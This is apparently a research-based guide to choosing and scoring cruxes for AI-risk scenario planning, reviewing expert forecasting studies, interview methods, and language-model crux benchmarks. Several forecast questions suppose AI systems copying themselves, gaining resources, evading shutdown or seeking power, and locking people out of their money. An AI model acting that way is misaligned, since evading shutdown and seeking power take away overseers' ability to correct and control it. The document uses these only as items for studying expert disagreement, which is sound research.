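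Estimates for rare events may also be unreliable. When members of the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the escalating disasters, their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%, which made the disasters a red flag. After about an hour's work on the question, the median was 17%, which made them a green flag. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

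### Where the scores can mislead

**Cause or evidence.** "What is your probability of U if C happens?" can be read in two ways. The causal reading changes C and keeps everything else the same, while the evidential reading also considers what else must be true in a world where C has happened. The two readings can disagree about whether C raises or lowers the probability of U. Suppose AI development is equally likely to turn out calm, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or alarming, with a 30% risk. A testing law would cut either risk by a fifth, and legislators would pass it in 20% of calm cases and 80% of alarming ones. The risk is then 20.8% in worlds with the law and 14% in worlds without it. Learning that the law had passed should therefore raise a person's estimate of the risk, even though the law reduces the risk in both calm and alarming cases.

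Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants gave evidential answers, so their results can't show whether an event would itself make the world safer. Evidential answers are acceptable for choosing axes, because a scenario describes a whole world and not a single change, but using them to judge a policy would be a serious mistake. The survey question should make the intended reading explicit, for example by asking what people would think either if they learned in 2031 that the law had passed, or if legislators passed it tomorrow for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers.

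Comparing group medians can make a question look like a strong crux even when most of the group would not change their beliefs. Suppose one person is at 10% and another at 30% whatever the answer, while a third would move to 40% after a yes and 15% after a no. The group's median is 30% after a yes and 15% after a no, although only one person moved. This happened in the study with a question about whether AI would become a partisan issue in the US. The concerned group's medians were 30% and 16.9%, yet its median VOI was zero. Scoring each person first and then taking the median of the scores, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The spread of scores also matters, because a median of zero can hide a minority for whom the crux matters a great deal.

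A question may score badly because of its wording, even if its topic is important. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030 had a median VOI of zero in both groups. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another could not tell who would judge them. Two people may also interpret the same question differently. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a skeptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition. A planner should try a second wording before dropping a topic that scores badly.

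The opposite mistake is to include part of the ultimate question in the crux. "Will AI kill most people by 2090?" would score very well as a crux for catastrophe by 2100, but it would explain almost nothing. *The promise of conditional forecasting* rules out cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question.

**The choice of measure.** Dai and colleagues list other ways to score a question and note that they can rank the same questions differently. For Alice's three questions, the average change column gives the expected movement in her estimate, in percentage points, and ranks the law above the disaster. VOI ranks the disaster above the law because it gives extra weight to large changes of mind. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a yes is if U is true than if U is false, ranks the disaster first by a wide margin. It measures how strong the evidence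 from a yes would be but not how likely a yes is, so it is better suited to finding red flags than to choosing axes.

Planners who keep the original probabilities can calculate all of these and see whether a crux stays near the top on each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data and code for the 2023 study, lists all three probabilities for each participant and crux. It records P(U) separately for each crux because participants changed their estimates during the study, and using a participant's final figure throughout would give the wrong scores.

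## Eliciting cruxes from opposed experts

VOI and POM can rank cruxes, but somebody has to propose them first. The Forecasting Research Institute tried two ways of collecting cruxes for AI risk between 2022 and 2024. In its 2023 study, people with opposed views looked for cruxes together over eight weeks. In a separate project, interviewers worked with one expert at a time for about an hour. The institute reported on both in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Planners can repeat either procedure, but they should collect new probabilities because AI has changed so much since the participants gave theirs.

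### Eight weeks of structured argument

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe this method in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as one in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Each side must describe the other's view without caricaturing it, then both agree in advance on what evidence would shift their views. No experiment can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the participants mostly looked for events that would either happen or not by 2030.

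In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to persuade either group, and the institute wanted to explain this result. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely engaged with the arguments. The organisers had also chosen the tournament's questions themselves, and this time they wanted participants to find the questions that mattered.

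Rosenberg and colleagues ran the study in April and May 2023 as follows:

1. They chose the 11 skeptics from tournament participants who had put extinction from AI below 1%, and the 11 concerned participants from people whom they expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. They looked for people who would argue collaboratively, and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week.
2. The skeptics read a series of essays on transformative AI by Holden Karnofsky, along with other material on existential risk. Everyone forecast the ultimate question and explained their reasoning.
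3. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then suggested cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Between calls, the groups argued on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on particular topics and stepped in when an exchange became combative.
4. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, staff picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into yes-or-no questions and asked everyone for a "flash" forecast, which took about ten minutes per question. They covered 33 questions in this way.
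5. Staff wrote more rigorous versions of the best candidates and asked for about an hour's work on each, with written reasons. Only four questions got this treatment. They concerned self-copying AI, escalating disasters, AI regulation and transformative economic growth.
6. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

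The final survey checked whether the two groups had understood each other, and they mostly had. Both, for instance, listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence among the skeptics' best arguments. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. But simple ignorance of the other side's arguments probably doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed.

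### The cruxes the groups found

The table gives each group's median probability and median POM for ten of the questions due to resolve by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Probability, concerned | Probability, skeptics | POM, concerned | POM, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
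| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
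| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own | 2% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group's best near-term crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. The skeptics would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds, and the concerned group would learn only a little if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers' reasoning and expect them to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. If so, these questions are proxies for evidence that nobody has specified. They could be useful signposts but would make poor axes, because a scenario writer would still have to decide what had changed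 the experts' minds.

The two groups' other top cruxes barely overlapped. The concerned group's cruxes were about alignment, dangerous capabilities, and a war between major powers. The skeptics' were about lethal technology, AI that seeks power or interferes in elections, and an international safety body that includes the US and China. Ranked by VOI, the groups' top fives had no questions in common. Ranked by POM, the question about self-copying AI was in both top fives and came second for the skeptics.

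That makes self-copying AI the most promising basis for an axis that both groups would find informative. The question was also the most likely to narrow disagreement between individuals. The 22 participants form 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned person. Either the ten-minute or the one-hour version of the question was the best convergent crux for 49 of those pairs, while the next best question ranked first for only seven.

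Even here, people disagreed about what the answer would mean. Some concerned participants would worry more if evaluators found these abilities, because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. Others would worry less, because the tests would have worked in time. An axis running from "evaluators find dangerous abilities" to "evaluators find none" would therefore mix uncertainty about what AI can do with uncertainty about whether anyone notices, so a planner should probably separate the two.

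The most divergent question in the study was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. In the median pair, a concerned participant, alias Riley, put the risk at 30% and would move to 15% if the researchers did and to about 34% if they did not. A skeptic, alias Claire, put it at 0.0000001% and would not move either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their views, which would leave Riley further from Claire.

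Six questions had zero VOI for the median member of both groups, including the ones about growth and mandatory testing. Testing scored zero even though the groups' medians were 70 percentage points apart, the widest gap on any question. Growth scored zero partly because its threshold was 4%. Some participants pointed out that US growth had passed that level in the late 1990s, so another such period would not be very surprising. A separate question about transformative growth, meaning more than 15% in a single year before 2070, had a median POM of 8.93% for the concerned group, the highest score in the study, and 0.02% for the skeptics. So whether growth works as an axis for the concerned group depends on how far apart its ends are.

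The time spent on each forecast also mattered. The skeptics' median POM for the self-copying question rose from 0.05% after ten minutes to 0.90% after about an hour on a slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability that the event would happen fell from 40% to 25%. A ten-minute filter can evidently miss a crux that would rank near the top after more thought, and the forecasters never spent longer on 29 of the 33 flash questions.

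With only 11 people in each group, small differences in the table mean little. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a few rankings, including those of the top cruxes, held up when they allowed for chance. They also did not ask how people would respond if several of the events happened together, which a planner needs to know before crossing two axes.

### Interviews and conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected cruxes by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. A conditional tree is a diagram of events leading to an ultimate question, and each event has a factor showing how much it changes the probability. In their illustration, learning that someone has had a vaccine halves the chance that they are infected, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. If the chance starts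 at 10%, it falls to 5% and then rises to 17.5%.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first explained the tree with a drawing and mentioned a $1,000 prize for producing one of the most valuable questions. The expert then estimated the probability that AI would reduce the world's population to below 5,000 by 2100, and described the main forces that could raise or lower that probability.

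Next they built the first step of the tree, which took 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewer asked which event by 2030, with at least a 10% chance of happening, would most raise the expert's estimate. After the expert brainstormed, the interviewer read the ideas back and asked for the best one, or for a combination joined by "and" or "or". The expert added detail and said what their estimate would be if the event happened. They repeated the process for 2050 and 2070, tracing a path of increasingly strong warnings. If an expert's estimate was already very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower it instead.

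After the interviews, eight question writers turned the interviewers' notes into precise questions, so the experts did not have to write them. They drafted several versions of each idea and compared them on how well each matched what the expert meant, how easily someone could judge the outcome, and how much work it would give forecasters. They also changed thresholds that made an answer almost certain in advance. The interviewer had the final say, and the expert could comment.

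One expert suggested a warning event in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives, perhaps by blacklisting them. The finished question could resolve "yes" in several ways, one of which was AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's people from a significant part of their money for a year. This condition is much easier to check, but an automated fraud filter could meet it without taking control of anyone's life in the sense the expert meant.

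The interviews led to 75 questions, too many for anyone to forecast carefully. Eight skeptical superforecasters therefore spent about a minute on each, giving probabilities that McCaslin and colleagues could use to calculate a rough VOI. Five of the researchers' teammates and collaborators stood in for the concerned experts and picked the questions they thought those experts would find most informative. A shortlist then went into a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question. Eleven concerned experts answered three or six questions each.

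Finally, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four high-scoring questions. They estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. On average, they thought the risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did.

McCaslin and colleagues also published a simpler tree with two of the questions, which gives four combinations, as in a workshop's two-by-two matrix. One question is whether experts will conclude by 2030 that small groups could eventually make a pathogen capable of causing extinction. The other is whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. The superforecasters gave the worst combination, where both happen, a 2.82% chance. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.94% overall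 and 6.21% if both happen. A workshop would normally write a story for each combination without estimating these probabilities, and might give the worst one as much attention as the others.

Two superforecasters also raised their overall estimates of extinction risk roughly fourfold after the main survey, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. The average estimate in that survey had been about 0.25%. Events in the months between the surveys may have caused the change, or thinking through the combinations may have. Planners who ask about combinations should let people revise their overall estimates and then recalculate the scores.

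### How much better were the interview questions?

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview questions with ten from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets, which they chose mostly by how many people had engaged with them. The superforecasters scored both sets for POM, and nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions about later years, they were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

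One answer accounts for a good part of the ninefold result. The top-scoring question for 2030, about AI locking people out, had an average POM of 3.55%. One superforecaster thought this event only 0.5% likely, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. About half of the extinction risk this person saw came from this event, so their POM was 25%. Without that answer, the question's average would fall to about 0.5% and the advantage of the interview questions to roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because it seemed genuine, and in a group of eight, one unusual person may represent a sizeable minority of a larger population.

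The result is also hard to interpret because the two sets of questions were selected differently. The same superforecasters had helped choose the interview questions by giving one-minute forecasts, while nobody had filtered the platform questions for VOI. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions drawn at random from those that both the superforecasters and the experts' stand-ins had ranked in the bottom half. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, compared with 0.12% for the ten platform questions. The weaker half of the interview questions may therefore be no better than popular platform questions, and much of the interview questions' advantage may come from the filtering. A fairer test would filter a large batch of platform questions in the same way.

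The raters were also all skeptics who had taken part in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The concerned experts rated only two platform questions, but one of them, about whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, had the third-highest POM of the 13 questions in their survey. This suggests that the advantage might be smaller for people who are worried about AI, though this evidence is also weak because only four experts answered the question.

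A test this small can support the claim that searching for informative questions and then filtering them works better than taking the most popular ones, at least for people like these superforecasters. This isn't very surprising, since platforms do not choose questions for their value of information. The test cannot show which interview question is best, because no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. No one rated the drivers that a workshop would have chosen, either.

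The interviews did bring up subjects that the platforms had neglected. Harms caused by AI made up about 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions, compared with 7% on the platforms, and alignment made up 20%, compared with 12%. One researcher judged that existing platform questions fully or mostly captured only two of the experts' 31 ideas about alignment. For a planner worried about missing something important, finding these gaps may be as useful as the VOI scores.

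### Choices and failures at each step

The two procedures differ at almost every step:

| Step | Adversarial collaboration | Conditional trees |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes cruxes | Opposed pairs and staff, over eight weeks | One expert at a time, in about an hour |
| Who words them | Staff, quickly at first and carefully for the last four | Eight question writers, with feedback from interviewers |
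| First forecast | 10 minutes each on 33 questions, by both groups | 1 minute each on 75 questions, by superforecasters |
| Longer forecast | About an hour on each of 4 questions | About 20 minutes on each shortlisted question |

Experts in the interviews tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their own technique encouraged this, and think a minimum probability higher than the 10% they set might work better. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not follow the format, which made their ideas hard to turn into questions. Experts who expected very rapid progress found the dates 2050 and 2070 of little use, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own years.

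The interviewers asked how far each event would change the expert's estimate, but failed to ask how likely the expert thought the event was. Without that probability, nobody could calculate VOI from the interviews alone. Future interviewers can easily avoid this mistake by using the script McCaslin and colleagues published, which includes the missing question.

The stand-ins for the concerned experts knew that group well but predicted its judgements badly. For questions about the years up to 2030, they tended to give higher ratings to the questions the experts rated lower. The experts' second-highest near-term question, on whether AI will buy goods and services by itself, was one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half. Planners should therefore ask members of each camp directly, even if they can get only a few answers from each.

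Getting those answers is difficult. Experts were happy to give an hour-long interview but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. Rating is slow, and many of the forecasters at first gave probabilities that contradicted each other. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews, with only one or two finished questions from each interview.

The superforecasters' one-minute estimates of the probability of extinction if an event happened were very similar to their estimates in the longer survey, with a correlation of 0.92. Their estimates of the event's probability were less stable, with a correlation of 0.5, and rose from an average of 19% to 28%. A quick round can therefore remove questions that would change nobody's mind, but planners should keep a generous shortlist and include a few rejected questions as a check.

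A planner with a modest budget could combine the two procedures. Short interviews with several people from each side would supply candidate questions. Both sides would then quickly rate the whole list, and opposed pairs would meet to discuss only the best questions and look for wordings that both people interpret the same way. Nobody has tested this combination, but it avoids stand-ins and reserves the expensive discussions for promising questions.

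### When a scenario question goes wrong

The institute had a different wording problem in a later project. It began surveying a panel of experts in June 2025 and reported on it that year in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some modern homes.

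Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress, not how probable each scenario was. This gave the institute a definite result for scoring and rewarding their answers, even though "rapid progress" has no exact definition. But the institute first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that it would happen.

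A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made three objections and later recounted them in a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. One was that the institute had left out the words "best matching". Those words matter because a world with much less progress than the slow scenario describes would still count as slow, since no other option would be closer. The institute quickly agreed to add the qualification.

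Another objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both expect an average vote of 23%, but the second would answer 0% if giving the most likely result instead of the average. The answers alone therefore don't show how likely a panelist thinks rapid progress is.

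The critic had less success with the remaining objection, that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that panelists had no way to reject all three scenarios. A LEAP report author replied that "best matching" already covered slower worlds, and that more scenarios would have lengthened the survey. The author added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, so people evidently read the same description very differently.

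The institute accepted the point about vote shares after titotal took up the argument. According to an update posted under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the institute corrected both the announcement and the report. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Planners who want the probability of a scenario should ask for it directly and offer "none of these" as an answer. They should also ask about the main parts of each scenario separately. Two people who both choose the moderate progress scenario may agree about software but disagree completely about robots, and a single question about the whole scenario would hide that crux.

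## Finding cruxes in written arguments and with language models

Interviews and adversarial collaborations take up a lot of experts' time, but many of these experts have already argued their case in podcasts, essays and surveys. Planners can look for cruxes there, and with language models they can search far more of this material than a research team could read. They can also use the models to generate new cruxes. In both cases, planners still have to check whether anyone's conclusions depend on the cruxes.

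### Arguments about AI risk on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, had said about AI's risks. Language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and the premises that supported it. The first version of the study sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A revision from September 2026 covers episodes up to March 2026 and uses five types:

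- Definitional premises say what a term covers, for example what counts as controlling an AI system.
- Factual premises are about the past or present: nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
- Forecasts say what will happen: AI systems will eventually modify themselves.
- Causal premises say what leads to what: breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, which stops any one company from gaining a lasting advantage.
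- Evaluative premises say what is good or bad: contact with a human is better than contact with a machine.

Two models worked on each argument separately, and a third compared their results and produced the final version. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated, which the models filled in by assuming that the argument was meant to make sense. Guests left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated but only 9% of factual ones. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. The filled-in premises are still guesses, and a planner working from a transcript cannot ask the guest to confirm them.

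The models then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest. On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, compared with only 37% on employment. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether governments need to step in. An axis running from optimism to pessimism about jobs would separate many people who don't contradict each other.

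The models searched each contradictory pair for premises that could not both be true. They labeled a disagreement a "root" if settling the others would not remove it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements follow from that one. The table compares the types of root disagreement with how often each type of premise appears in the arguments.

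| Type of premise | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: all premises | Employment: roots | Employment: all premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Guests often cite facts but seldom disagree about them. Values also cause fewer disagreements than their share of the premises would suggest, and Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found in their eight-week collaboration that the dispute was not mainly moral. This helps scenario builders, because scenarios can show different causes and outcomes much more easily than different values.

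Koçak and colleagues summarise the existential risk debate as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as a designed product whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while pessimists see a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Each position combines several claims. The most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, is about timing. Another, that AI lacks the drives evolution gave living things, is about motives. Someone could accept either one and reject the other, so a planner should probably score them separately rather than use design versus emergence as a single axis.

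A root disagreement may also not be a crux. LeCun's argument reaches its conclusion by three parallel routes, so refuting a premise in one might not change his mind. Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said in public, which may differ from their private reasons. Nobody asked the guests how their views would change if a premise turned out to be false.

### What forecasters write beside their numbers

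Written reasons are more useful when they come with a forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* draws on 1.7 million words that participants wrote to explain their answers in the first three surveys. Experts and superforecasters wrote just over 600,000 of them, and members of the public wrote the rest. For each question, the researchers compared the reasons people gave for high forecasts with the reasons they gave for low ones.

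One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more. The participants were writing in 2025 and AI has improved since then, but their reasons still illustrate what this kind of analysis can find:

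| High forecasts | Low forecasts |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's chief has said that his team is close to solving one | Mostly don't mention this, or dismiss it as corporate talk |
| AI is winning medals in mathematics competitions | Competition problems take an afternoon and need only known techniques |
| Better versions of current models will be enough | The problems need new kinds of AI |
| Any meaningful help counts as "substantially assist" | The help must be something people could not have managed without AI |

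The last row is a dispute about wording, which a better question would remove. The first row may partly reflect who had heard the news. The third row is the best candidate for an axis, especially because it comes up elsewhere. People who expected slow AI progress in general also doubted that current methods would be enough. Practical limits also recur. Participants mentioned energy when forecasting the speed of AI progress, building permits when forecasting electricity use, and drug approval rules when forecasting AI-discovered medicines. A reason that affects many forecasts is probably a better basis for an axis than one that affects a single forecast, so planners should count how many questions each reason appears under.

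### Cruxes named in advance

All of this assumes that the reasons people give are the ones their conclusions depend on. Interviewers make a similar assumption when they ask experts to name their cruxes. Reber and colleagues tested it on language models, which can forecast the same event many times without remembering their earlier answers. The models made about 30 forecasts for each of 15 events on Metaculus and nine for each of 59 games in a US college basketball tournament. The researchers then collected cruxes in three ways:

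1. They asked a model in advance which questions the forecasts would disagree on.
2. They took one finished forecast and extracted the cruxes from its reasoning.
3. They compared the finished forecasts two at a time and recorded the factual questions on which each pair took different sides.

The pairwise comparison was the standard for judging the other two methods. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, and one from the pairwise comparison was how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

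To measure agreement, the researchers took 25 cruxes from each of two lists and used another model to group those that the same evidence would settle. The score is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. They then kept the same groups, shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, and recalculated the score. For the basketball games, the cruxes named in advance scored 13.4%, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For the Metaculus events, they scored 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling.

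This is worse than chance, since the shuffled score shows how much two lists would overlap if they were random samples from the same pool of cruxes. A lower score means that the lists tend to cover different things, not that the cruxes named in advance are false or useless. Cruxes from a single finished forecast did much better, scoring 18.8% against a shuffled 25.1% for the games and 48.5% against a shuffled 44.0% for the Metaculus events.

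The difference arose partly because the cruxes named in advance were vaguer. Asking for more specific ones reduced the gap in the basketball test from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. Most of the models were small, and on Metaculus the model naming cruxes did not have the search results that the forecasts relied on. The test also counts every crux equally, so the mismatch matters much less if the cruxes missing from the advance list would hardly have changed the forecasts.

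The result is a reason to be suspicious of cruxes that experts name in interviews, but it doesn't show that experts get them wrong. Experts may or may not know their own reasons better than a small model can predict its forecasts. Their disagreements also come from different training and experience, while a model's repeated forecasts differ because of chance and the material it read. Planners could run a similar test on experts by asking them to name their cruxes, having them write a full forecast some weeks later, and checking whether the high and low forecasts diverge on those cruxes. Until somebody does this, it seems wise to collect cruxes from both interviews and written forecasts.

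### Cruxes that move a market

CruxBench, by Dai and colleagues, tests whether a model can name an event that will change other people's beliefs. It uses 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each question, a model reads up to ten news articles and writes one crux that should have an answer within a 30-day window. Another model later finds the answer and when it became known. The score is based on how far the market's average price moved between the 24 hours before that moment and the 24 hours after.

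The market shows only what happened after a crux's actual answer, not what would have happened after the opposite one, so we can't calculate the VOI of a single crux. The average over many cruxes is still a fair estimate of a model's VOI. Cruxes with no clear answer score zero.

| Model | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
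| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| A randomly chosen moment | 0.007 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

For a question at 50%, a score of 0.007 corresponds to a price move to about 55%, and 0.016 to between 57% and 58%. Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. The hindsight score is not a realistic target, because the biggest price movements often follow events nobody could have predicted.

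The scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of general capability, which suggests that newer models will find better cruxes. Dai and colleagues could not test the latest models, whose training data might include the outcomes, and all eight models in the table are now behind the best public ones. However, eight models is a small sample for a correlation, and the best model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.023.

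The cruxes also helped three other models forecast the market questions. The models made predictions with and without knowing how a crux had turned out. Knowing how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had turned out reduced their average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, apparently because many were about public statements rather than actions.

Wording made a large difference. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market was on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two people. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux also required a suspect to be charged, which happened four days later. By then the market had already reacted, and the crux scored only 0.002 bits. The two cruxes are nearly the same for a scenario planner, so a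 test like this partly measures skill at wording, which matters more for choosing signposts than for choosing axes.

CruxBench also covers only questions that markets settle within months. No market can show which events would change a well-informed estimate of catastrophe by 2100, so models may be better or worse at finding those cruxes than these scores suggest.

### Can AI systems score cruxes too?

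Calculating the VOI of a crux for AI risk requires a conditional forecast, the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens. If models could supply these forecasts reliably, planners could score thousands of candidate cruxes with little effort. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a better test.

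Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one branch happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, and running the same game with and without a particular change. Alexander notes that forecasting the real world is harder, but the game may still show how much less accurate models are on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

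According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities whose growth speeds up but may suddenly change course. Some measures of AI progress could well grow this way. For now, a language model's score for an AI crux is a useful second opinion, but not a good enough reason to drop a question.

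### Machine candidates, human scores

Models are already good enough to supply candidates, since a bad suggestion costs only the time it takes to reject it. A planner could proceed as follows:

1. Gather written arguments from each camp and have two models extract the premises separately. Keep a link to each source passage, and mark any premise that the models filled in.
2. Have several strong models write many forecasts of the ultimate question from the same evidence, then compare the forecasts in pairs. In the basketball test, new cruxes were still appearing at the ninth forecast, so ten or twenty would be a sensible start. Ask the models directly for cruxes as well, because they will probably name different ones.
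3. Group the cruxes that the same evidence would settle, but keep the different versions. When two CruxBench models wrote very similar cruxes with numerical thresholds, the numbers differed 84% of the time. A person should choose the threshold that best fits the decision.
4. Add cruxes that experts have suggested and a few picked at random, without showing which are which. Then ask people from each camp for the probabilities needed to calculate VOI and POM, quickly for the whole list and more carefully for a shortlist.
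5. Ask AI forecasters for the same probabilities and keep them separate. Where they differ greatly from the human ones, ask the people to explain their answers before deciding whether to keep the question.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Human scoring is likely to be the main bottleneck, because scoring 300 candidate questions at a minute each would take one person five hours. Models can shorten the list by removing duplicates and questions with no clear answer, but people should decide which of the remaining cruxes matter.

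## How the choice of experts changes the cruxes found

If people decide which cruxes matter, the result depends on which people the planner asks. A panel can only propose cruxes that occur to its members. If one expert in ten would think of a particular crux, a randomly chosen panel of 11 has a 69% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in twenty would, the chance is 43%. The panel's make-up also affects the scores, because an average depends on how many members each camp has. A crux that matters a great deal to a fifth of the panel can score lower than one that matters moderately to everyone else.

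Expert panels are not random samples. People join because they saw an advertisement, a colleague recommended them, or they already care about the subject.

### Three ways of recruiting a panel

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting tournament that came before the 2023 adversarial collaboration, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited the experts by advertising and contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. The tournament covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI, so many of the 80 experts were not AI specialists.

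Critics thought its AI experts were the wrong ones, but for different reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Peter McCluskey, a participant who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He suspected that a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk had been enough to qualify. The blogger Scott Alexander worried that the AI experts might be people who "make robot arms" and had never met the arguments about extinction. Adding machine-learning researchers would address McCluskey's complaint, while adding people who have studied AI risk would address Alexander's. The two groups would probably propose different cruxes.

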